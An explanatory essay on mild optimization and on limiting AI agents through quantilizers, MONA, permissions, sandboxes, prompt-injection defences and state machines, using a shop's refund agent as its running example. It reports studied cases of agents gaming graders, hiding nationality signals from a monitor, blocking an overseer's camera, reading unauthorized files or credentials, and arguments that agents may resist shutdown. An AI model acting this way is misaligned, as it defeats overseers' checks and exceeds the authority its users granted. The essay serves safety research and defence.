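The oldest proposal is the satisficer. In the Google DeepMind survey *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe it as an agent that takes the first action whose value exceeds a threshold. They trace the idea to a 1956 paper by the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon.

Suppose the shop asks for a 5% cut in customer losses. This threshold rules out actions that achieve too little, but it allows extreme ones, such as hiding the refund form, which might cut recorded losses by 60%. Whether the agent hides the form depends on which action it considers first, which the threshold doesn't affect. If the agent has to be nearly certain of reaching 5%, extreme actions have an advantage because they leave a wide margin for error.

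A satisficer could also build a maximizer, or hand its task to one, since maximizing is a very effective way to reach a threshold. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises this objection to satisficing and presents a design by Jessica Taylor that might avoid it.

### How a quantilizer chooses

Taylor's design is the quantilizer. It chooses an action in four steps:

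1. Start from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each possible action. It might reflect how likely a human employee is to take each one.
2. Rank the actions by their score on the proxy.
3. Keep the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the probability.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its base probability.

With q = 1, the agent copies the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer over everything the base distribution could produce.

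A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows why the choice of q matters. A text generator has three possible answers. A good one and a mediocre one each have a probability of 49%, and a "hack" has a probability of 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but a flawed reward model scores them at 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reward model ranks the two common answers correctly, yet a maximizer always picks the hack. Applying quantilizers to the same numbers gives:

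| Rule | Chance of the hack | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Base distribution (q = 1) | 2% | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 4% | 0.88 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| Maximizer | 100% | 0.40 |

Some selection helps because it removes the mediocre answer. More selection hurts because the hack takes up a growing share of what remains.

### The guarantee

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the property behind the quantilizer's guarantee. If D(a) is the base probability of an action, the quantilizer picks that action with a probability of at most D(a)/q. Suppose each action also has some cost that the proxy misses, and that this cost is never negative. Multiplying each cost by the action's probability and adding up gives:

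expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution

If the shop's employees cause an average of $2 of unnoticed harm per case, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes at most $20 per case on average, whatever the harm consists of. According to MIRI, Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on average harm has a higher expected score.

Suppose exploits have a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the base distribution, as in the earlier search example. The chance of an exploit is then at most 0.1% with q = 0.1, 1% with q = 0.01, and 10% with q = 0.001. At q = 0.0001 the bound reaches 100% and no longer offers any protection.

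Similar limits apply to a search that keeps the best of n candidates, where the chance of an exploit is at most n times its base probability. A developer who samples 100 answers and keeps the best is therefore already using something close to a quantilizer with q = 0.01. In the earlier example with two bell curves, where average strategies and exploits are both worth 0, the expected real value would be 1.24 with q = 0.1, 1.87 with q = 0.01 and 2.16 with q = 0.001. It would drop to 0 with q = 0.0001, because the agent would pick only exploits.

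The guarantee can fail if the proxy misses large benefits as well as costs. Suppose some employees are curt and drive customers away, while others are so kind that they win back just as many, so the average unmeasured cost is zero. If the curt employees also close cases faster, an agent selected for speed will copy them and not the kind employees who made up for the harm. Carey proved that when unmeasured benefits have no upper limit, a quantilizer has no performance guarantee, and plain imitation is the only strategy that does.

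Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward but earned reward for leaning forward, so a maximizer learned to lean until it fell over. In another, a pinball program could trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely. The quantilizers learned from the best-scoring human demonstrations and did better than the maximizer in all three games.

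However, the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, with q = 0.01. In the other two games, they did somewhat worse than an agent that copied all the demonstrations. The theoretical guarantee applied only in pinball, so the theory was a poor guide to where the method would help.

### Why long tasks weaken the guarantee

A refund agent working toward a yearly target makes thousands of choices rather than one. If it quantilizes separately at each of T steps, the probability of each step can rise by a factor of 1/q, so the probability of a particular sequence of steps can rise by a factor of (1/q)ᵀ.

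Suppose an exploit takes several steps and the whole sequence has a base probability of 1 in 10,000. With q = 0.1, the upper bound on its probability is 1% if the agent makes two choices, 10% if it makes three, and 100% if it makes four.

The agent could keep the overall factor fixed by selecting less strictly at each step. Keeping it at 100 over 50 steps would require a q of 0.01^(1/50), or about 0.91, so the agent could discard only the worst 9% of its options at each step. Over 500 steps, it could discard only the worst 0.9% at each step.

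The exponential bound is a worst case, for exploits that need many steps, each of which must score well enough to survive selection. If a single action is enough, such as editing the file that records refunds, the risk grows much more slowly. With a base chance of 1 in 10,000 at every step and q = 0.1, the risk is at most 0.1% per step, or about 39% over 500 steps.

Another option is to quantilize over complete plans, by simulating many whole runs and picking one at random from the best tenth. This raises the probability of an exploit by at most a factor of 10, however long the plan. But longer plans drawn from the base distribution are more likely to contain an exploit in the first place. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of one, about 4.9% of 500-step plans would contain an exploit, so the bound would be 49%. Simulating a year of refunds realistically would also be difficult.

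*Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, offers a partial solution for tasks with many steps. It replaces the selection at each step with a penalty in the reward, and shows that a computer can find the resulting strategy about as efficiently as an ordinary optimal one. The result assumes, roughly, that each situation the agent passes through has its own harm and that these harms add up. This assumption fits poorly with exploits whose steps are each harmless but do damage in combination.

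### When the agent can't trust its reward

The base distribution needn't come from people. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna et al., 2017) considers an agent that sees only its own reward signal, which is false in some situations. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward. The paper's agent explores every situation, then picks one at random from those where the reward is above a threshold.

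If at most a share s of all situations have a false reward, the recommended threshold is 1 − √s, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent's average loss compared with the best possible agent is then at most 1 − (1 − √s)². When 0.1% of situations have a false reward, the threshold is 0.97 and the loss is at most 0.06. When 10% do, the threshold falls to 0.68 and the loss could reach 0.53. An agent should therefore be less selective when more of its rewards may be false.

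This result requires that the agent can reach any situation and stay there, and that good situations are common. Everitt and colleagues tested the idea on a small grid in which one tile displayed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. One, two or four "goal" tiles had a true reward of 0.9. An ordinary learning agent spent nearly all its time on the false tile and averaged a true reward of 0.03 or less. The agent with the recommended threshold of 0.8 averaged 0.77 with four goal tiles and 0.50 with two, but only 0.05 with one. If a task has few good solutions, picking at random from the highest-scoring options doesn't help much.

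The kind of randomness matters too. Some standard methods randomize each individual action, but if many actions lead to the same false reward, the agent will still end up there most of the time. Similarly, if a language model wrote 100 plans for cutting the shop's losses and 90 of them edited the refund records in slightly different ways, picking one at random would offer almost no protection. The agent would have to group the plans by how they earn their score and then choose among the groups.

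### Aiming for a range

Another way to avoid maximizing is to set an upper limit on the goal as well as a lower one. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent whose goal is an "aspiration", a set of acceptable results on several measures at once. One example is an instruction to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. The shop could ask for losses to fall by 4% to 6%, with complaints and the share of approved refunds staying close to last year's levels.

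The agent first works out which results it can still achieve from each situation. It then provisionally picks an action by any method the designer likes. If that action would push the expected result too high, the agent chooses at random between it and an action that would lower the result, with probabilities that keep the average within the target range. It then adjusts the target for the next step and repeats the process. Dima and colleagues proved that the expected result always falls within the target range if the target was achievable at the start.

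Many actions can meet the target, so the designer can have the agent choose among them based on safety. The agent might prefer actions that resemble a default policy, or avoid situations from which it could cause a lot of disorder if it malfunctioned. Dima and colleagues advise against maximizing these safety measures too, since they are also proxies. Their agent is instead more likely to choose actions that score well on them.

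The guarantee covers averages, so a plan could meet a 5% target by achieving nothing half the time and 10% the other half. A preference for low variance would help. A target range also can't rule out exploits whose results fall within it. For example, an agent that edits the refund records can make recorded losses fall by exactly 5%. The extra measures make this harder only if the agent can't edit them too.

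The algorithm also needs a complete model of the environment, including the probability of every outcome. A shop's customers and software are much harder to model than the small problems for which this method has a proof. Dima and colleagues report that early experiments with learning agents were promising for a single measure.

### Penalties for unusual behaviour

Developers who train language models already use a softer limit. They subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which is usually the model as it was before that stage of training. The training then maximizes:

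score − β × KL divergence from the reference policy

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this formula multiplies each action's reference probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Unlike a quantilizer, this penalty sets no fixed limit on how likely an individual action can become. Suppose an exploit has a reference probability of 1 in 10,000, every honest action gets the same score, and β is 1. The exploit's probability rises to about 1.5% if it scores 5 points more than honest work, and to 69% if it scores 10 points more. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would keep it at 1% or less, whatever the margin. The penalty is therefore weakest when the proxy's errors are largest, unless the developer also caps the score.

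Carey identified a more serious problem with methods that choose the single action with the best weighted sum of score and resemblance to human behaviour. When actions vary continuously, each individual action has zero probability under the demonstrations, so the demonstrations don't limit how much harm the chosen action could do.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies language models that generate N answers and keep the one with the highest reward score. Before the choice is made, it subtracts a penalty from each answer's score, with larger penalties for more unusual answers. This works as long as the measure of unusualness is small for typical answers and large for strange ones. On an open-ended task, however, an unusual answer may be what the user hoped for. A rule that penalizes all unusual plans would reject a brilliant way to reduce fraud along with a plan to edit the records.

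### Training an agent not to plan ahead

*MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) limits how far ahead an agent optimizes, whereas the methods so far limit how much it optimizes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a task also reinforces the earlier steps that led to it, so an agent can learn to set up an exploit now and benefit from it later. MONA reinforces each step using only that step's immediate reward and an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task.

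Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two methods in three settings. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from 2024, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A grader rewarded tests for being correct but ignored how much they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, so that trivial code could pass them. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA produced a lower measured score but better programs. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for passing the tests also reinforced how the model had written them.

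In the next setting, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. Given two applications that were identical except for nationality, it praised the Welsh applicant's finances and questioned the English applicant's. With MONA, the model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

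The remaining setting was a simple grid where an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the game after one box, but the agent could block the camera and push in a second. As the researchers lengthened its optimization horizon, the agent went from completing the task properly to blocking the camera. When they made the overseer's judgments less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to succeed at all, but it still did well without cheating over a range of horizons.

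The overseer has to judge whether a step looks sensible before seeing how it turns out. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The hidden signals came back because summaries that leaked nationality led to better decisions.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the perfect overseer in the grid with a trained, imperfect one. In the data that Farquhar and colleagues released from the original experiments, the agent with ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of runs, while the MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%. With the trained overseer, the best MONA agent never cheated either, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of runs. It had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so it may not have learned the task.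 Its result is therefore little evidence about whether a competent agent would cheat under the same overseer.

MONA doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer, as agents did in several of the experiments described earlier. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step the largest unit that an overseer can judge accurately. Step size then depends on verifiability, so a task with many possible strategies can have long steps if they are easy to evaluate.

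The method also applies only during training, so a company that rents a finished model can't use it. A model that has already learned to game its objective may continue to do so.

### Finding a trustworthy base distribution

A quantilizer is only as safe as its base distribution. Demski and Garrabrant like that it can be safe without anyone having to trust each action, but they ask where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its expected error. These questions are hardest to answer for new tasks. A shop has records of thousands of ordinary refunds, but no records of people spending a year reducing losses with full access to its systems.

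A language model trained to imitate human writing is a partial answer, because it can propose plausible actions for tasks that nobody has recorded. But companies usually train agents further with reinforcement learning before selling them, and this can make gaming much more common. If an agent already games 30% of its runs, as METR's results imply for o3 on one set of research tasks, a quantilizer built on it with q = 0.1 guarantees no limit on gaming, because the bound is ten times 30%, which is more than 100%.

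The base distribution also has to contain good solutions. If only one attempt in a million solves a hard problem, an agent needs a q of about one in a million to solve it reliably. There is then no useful bound on the probability of any exploit at least as common as the solution. Quantilizing therefore can't safely handle the most difficult open-ended projects, although it could still help with work that competent people do reasonably well and the agent only needs to do somewhat better.

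The claim that a quantilizer won't hand its job to a maximizer has a similar problem. MIRI argues that it won't if such delegation is bizarre under the base distribution. That may have seemed likely in 2015, but today an employee who wants to cut losses might well use software that optimizes prices or staffing, so a realistic base distribution would make delegation fairly common.

### Could a quantilizer still seek power?

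Alexander Turner and colleagues argue in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) that an agent can seek power without maximizing. Their argument covers decision rules that can be directed at many different goals. If an agent can reach more outcomes by staying in operation than by accepting shutdown, most goals will favour staying in operation. The paper includes quantilizers among these rules, as does Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

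Suppose there are ten possible outcomes with equal base probability, and the agent is switched off in only one of them. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks whichever outcome ranks highest. For nine out of ten randomly chosen goals, that outcome requires the agent to avoid being switched off. Even with q = 1, the agent would avoid it 90% of the time.

This example depends heavily on the assumption that all outcomes are equally likely. Turner's formal treatment also uses a uniform base distribution, but Taylor proposed weighting actions by how likely a human is to take them. If resisting shutdown has a probability of only 1 in 1,000 under the base distribution, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 resists at most 10% of the time. That is still far too often for a powerful system, but far below 90%. Turner's result shows that picking at random from the top of the list isn't safe in itself, but it doesn't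 show that a quantilizer with a cautious base distribution and a fairly large q is unsafe.

### The cost in performance

Shah and colleagues don't expect satisficers or quantilizers to improve safety enough to justify the lost performance, because weaker optimization limits all of an agent's planning and execution, the great majority of which is harmless. This is their judgment, and they don't measure how much performance is lost.

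How much performance an agent loses by optimizing less depends on the task. In the example with three answers, a moderate quantilizer did better than both the base distribution and the maximizer, so limiting optimization sacrificed no performance. Everitt and colleagues discuss a boat-racing game in which an agent drove in circles to collect points and lost every race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so they estimate that a quantilizer could give up about 20% of the score and choose among many winning strategies. But when a reliable checker makes gaming nearly impossible, as with formal proofs, weaker optimization reduces performance and has almost no benefit.

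Taylor suggested limiting an agent's impact only in a chosen domain, so that less performance is lost. The shop might want cautious, human-like behaviour toward customers while letting the agent optimize the warehouse schedule as hard as it can. This approach still requires someone to know which domain needs protection.

Shah and colleagues are more favourable toward limits on the planning horizon, because these needn't make an agent worse at short tasks. A crude version could leave an agent unable to plan for the long term, but an overseer's approval can supply some of the missing foresight. Their preference seems reasonable for training. However, they overstate the evidence when they count MONA as an exception to the general lack of tests on frontier systems, because its experiments used a small model on two-step tasks.

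Limiting an agent to strategies that people understand in advance may also rule out good ones. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would probably never have produced AlphaGo's Move 37, because experts wouldn't have approved it. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA on current systems, because they considered the risks still limited, and recommended more monitoring instead. Eighteen months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which makes the advice against using MONA harder to defend.

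### Setting the limit for an open-ended task

The guarantee suggests a simple way to choose q:

q = chance of an exploit under the base distribution ÷ highest acceptable chance

If the base chance is 1 in 10,000 and the shop can accept a 1% chance, it can set q to 0.01. If a more open-ended version of the task raises the base chance to 1 in 1,000, q has to rise to 0.1, which means weaker optimization. If openness adds only honest strategies, q can stay the same or fall. *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, recommends setting the percentage according to risk tolerance, which amounts to choosing the acceptable chance in the formula based on the stakes.

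The value of q needed to limit exploits depends heavily on the model. In Thaman's benchmark, GPT-4o exploited 0.9% of the standard tasks and 4.1% of the hard ones. If a company treated the model's ordinary behaviour as the base distribution and accepted a 10% chance of an exploit, q would have to be at least 0.09 for the standard tasks and 0.41 for the hard ones. o3 exploited more than 10% of even the standard tasks, so it would exceed the company's limit without any selection, and no value of q would be enough.

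The formula also requires someone to know the base chance of an exploit, including exploits nobody has discovered. Everitt and colleagues leave open how an agent could adjust its own threshold as it learns. Setting an aspiration range raises a similar problem. A shop could base the range on how much its losses normally vary from year to year, but a company trying something new has no such history.

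If people can judge a sample of results, a developer can find the limit by starting with a large q and reducing it gradually until the judged quality stops improving. The KL divergence between a quantilizer and its base distribution is about ln(1/q), so the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reward models roughly indicates where to stop. If real quality peaked at d = 2, for example, the KL divergence would be 4 and q would be e⁻⁴, or about 2%.

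Nobody appears to have published a test of a quantilizer or an aspiration-based agent using current language-model agents on long, open-ended tasks. A basic test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could have an agent attempt each SpecBench project 100 times, then compare the attempt that scores highest on the visible tests with one picked at random from the ten highest-scoring. If random selection narrowed the gap between visible and held-out test scores more on large projects than on small ones, that would be direct evidence for optimizing less hard as tasks grow.

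For now, the most practical form of mild optimization is a limit on the number of attempts. Zhao and colleagues found that more rounds of editing programs for graphics processors widened the gap between visible and real improvements. A developer can stop an agent after 10 rounds without needing a base distribution or access to the model's training, although the limit will also prevent some real improvements.

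## Limiting what an agent can do: instructions, permissions and sandboxes

An agent that optimizes less hard can still take any action it finds. A developer can instead limit its actions directly, by telling the agent what not to do or by making some actions impossible.

### Telling the agent what not to do

Instructions are easy to add, but they can fail completely. METR tested them on an RE-Bench task in which o3 had to speed up a script that trains a language model. METR added one of four instructions to the prompt, ran each version 20 times, and counted how often o3's first response included a plan to game the task. The rate was 80% with the original prompt and between 70% and 95% with the additions, which included requests to use the intended method, not to cheat and not to reward hack. When the prompt presented the task as scientific research with real-world consequences, o3 still planned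 to game it in 14 of 20 runs.

With so few runs, METR could have missed a modest benefit. But o3 could probably already identify what people wanted. When METR asked it whether one of its gaming plans on another task followed the user's intentions, it answered no all 10 times. An instruction that only restates what people want is therefore unlikely to change much.

A threat worked better than a prohibition in *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*. Forbidding o3 to copy the reference model made no difference, but when the sentence "Any attempt on cheating will result in disqualification" was added to the prompt, o3 gamed 3 of 10 runs, down from all 10. A drop that large would be very unlikely if the warning had no effect, though the model that judged the runs may have missed subtler gaming. The threat may have worked because disqualification would make gaming score badly, whereas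 a plain prohibition leaves the score unchanged.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tried two kinds of instruction on a wider range of tasks. One kind, which named the exploit and prohibited it, lowered the average exploit rate of every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Gaming almost disappeared in the sales job but fell much less in the programming puzzles. The large drop in the sales job supports the suspicion that some models had misread its rules.

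The other instruction gave the model a permitted way to give up on an impossible task. It greatly reduced gaming by the OpenAI and xAI models, but gaming by the others stayed the same or rose slightly. It worked best in a data-entry job where one task file was empty. Grok 4 still invented an answer in 7% of those runs, and every other model did so in less than 3%.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues warn that prohibitions would probably work less well in real use, because developers can't name exploits they don't know about. This is a bigger problem for open-ended tasks, where the agent has more strategies that nobody has thought of.

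People also set limits on everyday work in words. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents respect such limits when no software enforces them. They built 286 short tasks from 44 documented cases of overstepping. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and the rate was almost the same at low and high reasoning effort. In one task, a user asked for a target figure from the agent's workspace, but Gemini 3.8 Flash searched outside the workspace and read a private finance file.

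Agents can overstep their limits much more often when a shortcut is tempting. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, gave agents 648 tasks, each with a slower permitted route and an unauthorized shortcut. The most capable models overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. For 86% of the tasks examined, at least one run completed the task within its limits, so overstepping was usually unnecessary. The researchers designed the tasks as a stress test, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work.

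### Limits that software enforces

A language model only produces text, so when an agent uses a tool, the model writes a request and an ordinary program carries it out or rejects it. A developer can set limits in that program or in the systems behind it. In version (c) of the refund job, where the agent has to "reduce customer losses", the shop could set six such limits.

| Limit | What enforces it | In the refund job |
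|---|---|---|
| Allow-list of tools | The program that runs tool calls rejects any tool not on the list | The agent can read orders, write to customers and issue refunds, but has no tool for changing prices |
| Read-only files | The operating system refuses changes | The agent can read the refund policy and the loss records but can't edit them |
| Separate credentials | Each service checks the account that sends a request | The agent's account works for refunds but not for payroll |
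| Spending budget | The payment system adds up what the agent has spent | $200 per refund and $2,000 per day |
| Time budget | A separate program stops the agent | 30 minutes per case |
| Network isolation | The sandbox blocks all other connections | The agent can reach the order system and the mail server only |

A total budget suits open-ended tasks because nobody has to predict the agent's strategy. With a daily limit of $2,000, the agent can refund at most $730,000 in a year. The shop can calculate that figure in advance, though it may find it far too high. The $200 limit on each refund is weaker on its own because the agent could split a $600 refund into three payments.

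An allow-list offers little protection if one of its tools can do almost anything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which the company's coding agent can use tools that only read or search and can edit files within the project folder, while most other actions go to an automated check. Some users had given the agent permission to run any command or any Python program. Auto mode ignores such broad permissions, because they would let the most dangerous actions skip the check. Anthropic admits that its list of permissions to ignore is incomplete.

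Separate credentials also won't protect the shop if the agent can find others. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent that couldn't log in to a service searched configuration files for other access tokens instead of asking for access. Many services use a standard called OAuth to grant limited access without sharing a password. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the group that maintains the standard is examining whether its assumptions still hold when software agents act with less human involvement.

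Sandboxes need maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability. Giving an agent network access for a task also weakens the isolation. Setup mistakes can be serious, as when an evaluation that was meant to be offline left Claude models connected to the internet.

Even perfect enforcement wouldn't stop the refund agent from gaming its target. It could reject valid claims, or delay them until the next financial year, using only the permissions in the table. The limits protect the loss records from tampering and cap the money at risk, but they don't make recorded losses a better measure of good service.

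### Removing known shortcuts

The best evidence for enforced limits comes from Thaman, who compared the usual sandbox of the Reward Hacking Benchmark with a hardened version. Thaman applied four measures, separately and together:

- **Randomized outputs.** File names varied between runs, or a random code had to carry through from one step to the next.
- **Step verification.** The grader checked that the agent had really carried out each step.
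- **Reduced file access.** The agent could see only the inputs for the current step, which it couldn't change, plus a folder for its results and another for temporary files.
- **Stricter evaluation boundaries.** The grader ran outside the sandbox, its files were protected from changes, and it rejected any result in the wrong format.

| Measures applied | Exploit rate | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|
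| None | 6.5% | |
| Randomized outputs | 5.2% | 20% |
| Step verification | 4.4% | 32% |
| Reduced file access | 4.1% | 37% |
| Stricter evaluation boundaries | 3.8% | 42% |
| All four | 0.8% | 88% |

Task success was 83.2% without the measures and 82.8% with all four, a difference that could be due to chance. If each measure had independently removed its own share of the exploits, the exploit rate with all four would have been about 1.3%. The actual rate was 0.8%, which suggests that the measures mostly block different exploits, so a developer who can apply only one shouldn't expect close to the full benefit.

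One of METR's examples shows why an agent shouldn't be able to access its grader. o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor, and the grader compared the program's output with a correct answer. o3's program searched the grader's memory, found the correct answer and returned it. This exploit would have failed if the grader had calculated the answer in a separate process that o3 couldn't access.

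Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns unless designers keep updating it. Testing more capable models may require more complex graders, and those models may find subtler exploits. The 0.8% figure could also be an underestimate, because the detection rules could have missed a new kind of exploit.

Hardening had so little downside here partly because Thaman knew which files each step required. The agent had some choice of method, but a designer could still list everything it needed to solve the tasks honestly. It is much harder to list what an agent will need to reduce a shop's losses over a year.

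### Choosing the actions before reading untrusted text

Security researchers have developed even stricter limits to deal with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read. For example, a customer's email might tell the agent to send $5,000 to an account. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. All six deliberately prevent the agent from solving arbitrary tasks.

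In the strictest design, the model only matches a request to one of a few predefined actions and never sees the results. A customer service agent might send a link to the customer's last order or direct them to the password settings. A more flexible agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks it to email today's schedule to their boss, a malicious calendar entry can change the text of the email but can't add a recipient or a second email.

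Another design uses two models, one that plans the work and controls the tools but never reads untrusted text, and one that reads the text but has no tools. The planning model uses a placeholder, such as "the order number in this email", to refer to information the other model extracts, without seeing its content.

CaMeL, a 2025 system by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, builds on the two-model design. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension, explains how it works. Applied to a refund, the process would go as follows:

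1. The planning model receives the shop's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program reads the email, extracts the order number, looks up the order and pays the refund.
2. A separate program, the interpreter, runs these steps. When it reaches the email, it has the model without tools extract the order number.
3. The interpreter labels every piece of data with its source and with who may read it.
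4. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the labels and allows or blocks the call. The shop's policy might require the account that receives the refund to come from the order database, so an account number from an email would fail.

The attacker can still affect what the system does by lying. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, untrusted data can influence which planned branch the system follows but can't add a new one. If the plan is to issue a refund when the customer reports damage and decline otherwise, a false report will still produce a refund.

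These designs are meant to stop attackers, not specification gaming, but a plan fixed in advance could also stop an agent from switching to an exploit it discovers along the way. For example, holding Claude Opus 4.6 to its original plan would have prevented it from searching for the BrowseComp benchmark's answers. A fixed plan offers no protection if the model includes the exploit from the start.

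### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL seems to reduce task completion only slightly when a planner can foresee the steps. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted injections, while completing a comparable share of the tasks.

The result was very different on six open-ended AgentDojo tasks, in which the agent discovers partway through that it needs other tools. *DRIFT* (2025), which introduces a rival defence of the same name, selected these tasks by hand. An agent without a defence completed 25.7% of its attempts, and one with CaMeL completed none. An agent with DRIFT, which can update its plan and permissions during the task, completed 17.8%, about 70% as many as the undefended agent.

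*AgentDyn* (2026) is a larger test, with 60 open-ended tasks that all require the agent to change its plan and follow some helpful instructions from third parties. CaMeL and DRIFT completed far fewer tasks than an undefended agent because both defenses depend heavily on the initial plan. DRIFT's ability to update its plan may therefore help less than its developers' test suggested.

Cao and colleagues found a similar drawback with a simpler setup, in which the agent writes a plan and then carries it out. For one of the Qwen models, the share of runs that overstepped fell from 61% to 8%, but the share that completed the task without overstepping also fell, from 37% to about 21%. Much of the apparent gain in safety came from the agent getting less done.

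### When nobody can list the actions

The main difficulty in writing an allow-list for an open-ended task is that nobody knows in advance which actions the task will need. A short list will often leave out something the agent needs, and a long one will probably include actions the agent can misuse.

*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has to run a set of tests and fix whatever fails. The general plan is obvious, but each repair depends on the error messages, and nobody can write instructions in advance for every possible error. The paper argues that agents need to change their plans during such tasks, and that their permissions often have to change too.

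Longer tasks are more likely to require an action that is missing from the list of permitted actions. Suppose each action a task requires has an independent 98% chance of being on the list, and a single missing action stops the agent. A task that requires 10 different actions can then succeed at most 82% of the time, and one that requires 100 at most 13%.

General-purpose tools avoid this problem but are much harder to control. A policy for a payment tool can check the recipient and the amount. But as *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out, the meaning of an action such as "click" depends on what is on the screen, so a policy that checks only the click can't distinguish opening a menu from sending money.

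Often the shop can list what it needs to protect even if it can't list everything the agent needs to do. Nobody knows every legitimate way to reduce customer losses, but none of them requires editing past loss records or reading payroll data. Blocking these few things leaves most of the agent's options open. For an open-ended task, the shop could therefore strictly limit access to the measure, money and credentials, and set looser limits on everything else. This is less reliable than a complete allow-list, because the shop may overlook something that needs protection.

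### Granting permissions as the task changes

A developer can also start an agent with few permissions and let it request more. Zhang and colleagues found some support for having agents ask. Agents exceeded their authority in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. The difference remained after adjusting for the model, the software around it, reasoning effort and subject area. But asking may not have caused the difference, since agents that ask may also be more cautious in other ways. The study also used a simulated user who was always available and refused every unauthorized proposal, which real users won't do.

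An agent can act without asking unless software blocks the action until someone grants permission. In the same experiment, agents consulted the user in 31.8% of runs overall, but Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in only 8.3%. The person or program that grants permission also needs reliable information about the request. If an agent has read a malicious email, its explanation of why it needs a new tool may come from the attacker.

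Soto (2026), in *When One Task Becomes Another*, proposes renewing an agent's authorization whenever its task changes materially. An agent can still be pursuing a legitimate goal when its workarounds exceed its original authority, so Soto wants the surrounding system, not the agent, to decide whether to allow the new action. In the refund job, an agent that went from settling claims to rewriting the refund policy would need new authorization. Software can't easily recognize a change of purpose, but it can detect signs of one, such as the first use of a tool or a message to a new kind of recipient.

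Reauthorization at these points would miss some overstepping. Cao and colleagues found that agents collected data they weren't authorized to access mostly between 20% and 50% of the way through a run. They tended to expand the task, or keep working after they should have stopped, between 60% and 80%. A check when the task changes might catch the later expansion, but the shop would need separate limits on data access from the start.

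An agent's task can also change by accident. Many agents lose or summarize their earlier conversation when it grows too long. *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks* (Zava, 2026) quotes an OpenAI report from October 2026 about an agent that began an unrelated, malicious email task after this happened. The agent wrote scripts to add an unauthorized recipient to an outgoing email but never ran them. Zava recommends that the system reload both the task and its permissions before the agent can use another tool. Reloading only the permissions might not be enough, because an agent with legitimate access to email could still use it for the wrong task.

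An agent's permissions will accumulate if nobody removes them, even if each one was reasonable when it was granted. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) recommends granting authority for one kind of action at a time, with a named person responsible and an expiry date. If the shop's agent gains two permissions a week and keeps them all, it will have over 100 after a year. If each expires after four weeks, it will never have more than about eight.

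## Fixing the order of steps with state machines

Permissions determine which actions an agent can take, but usually not when. A refund agent with a payment tool could pay a customer before anyone has checked the claim. A state machine prevents this by dividing the job into stages and using ordinary code to control when the agent can move from one to the next.

### States, transitions and conditions

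A state machine has five parts:

- a finite set of states
- a start state
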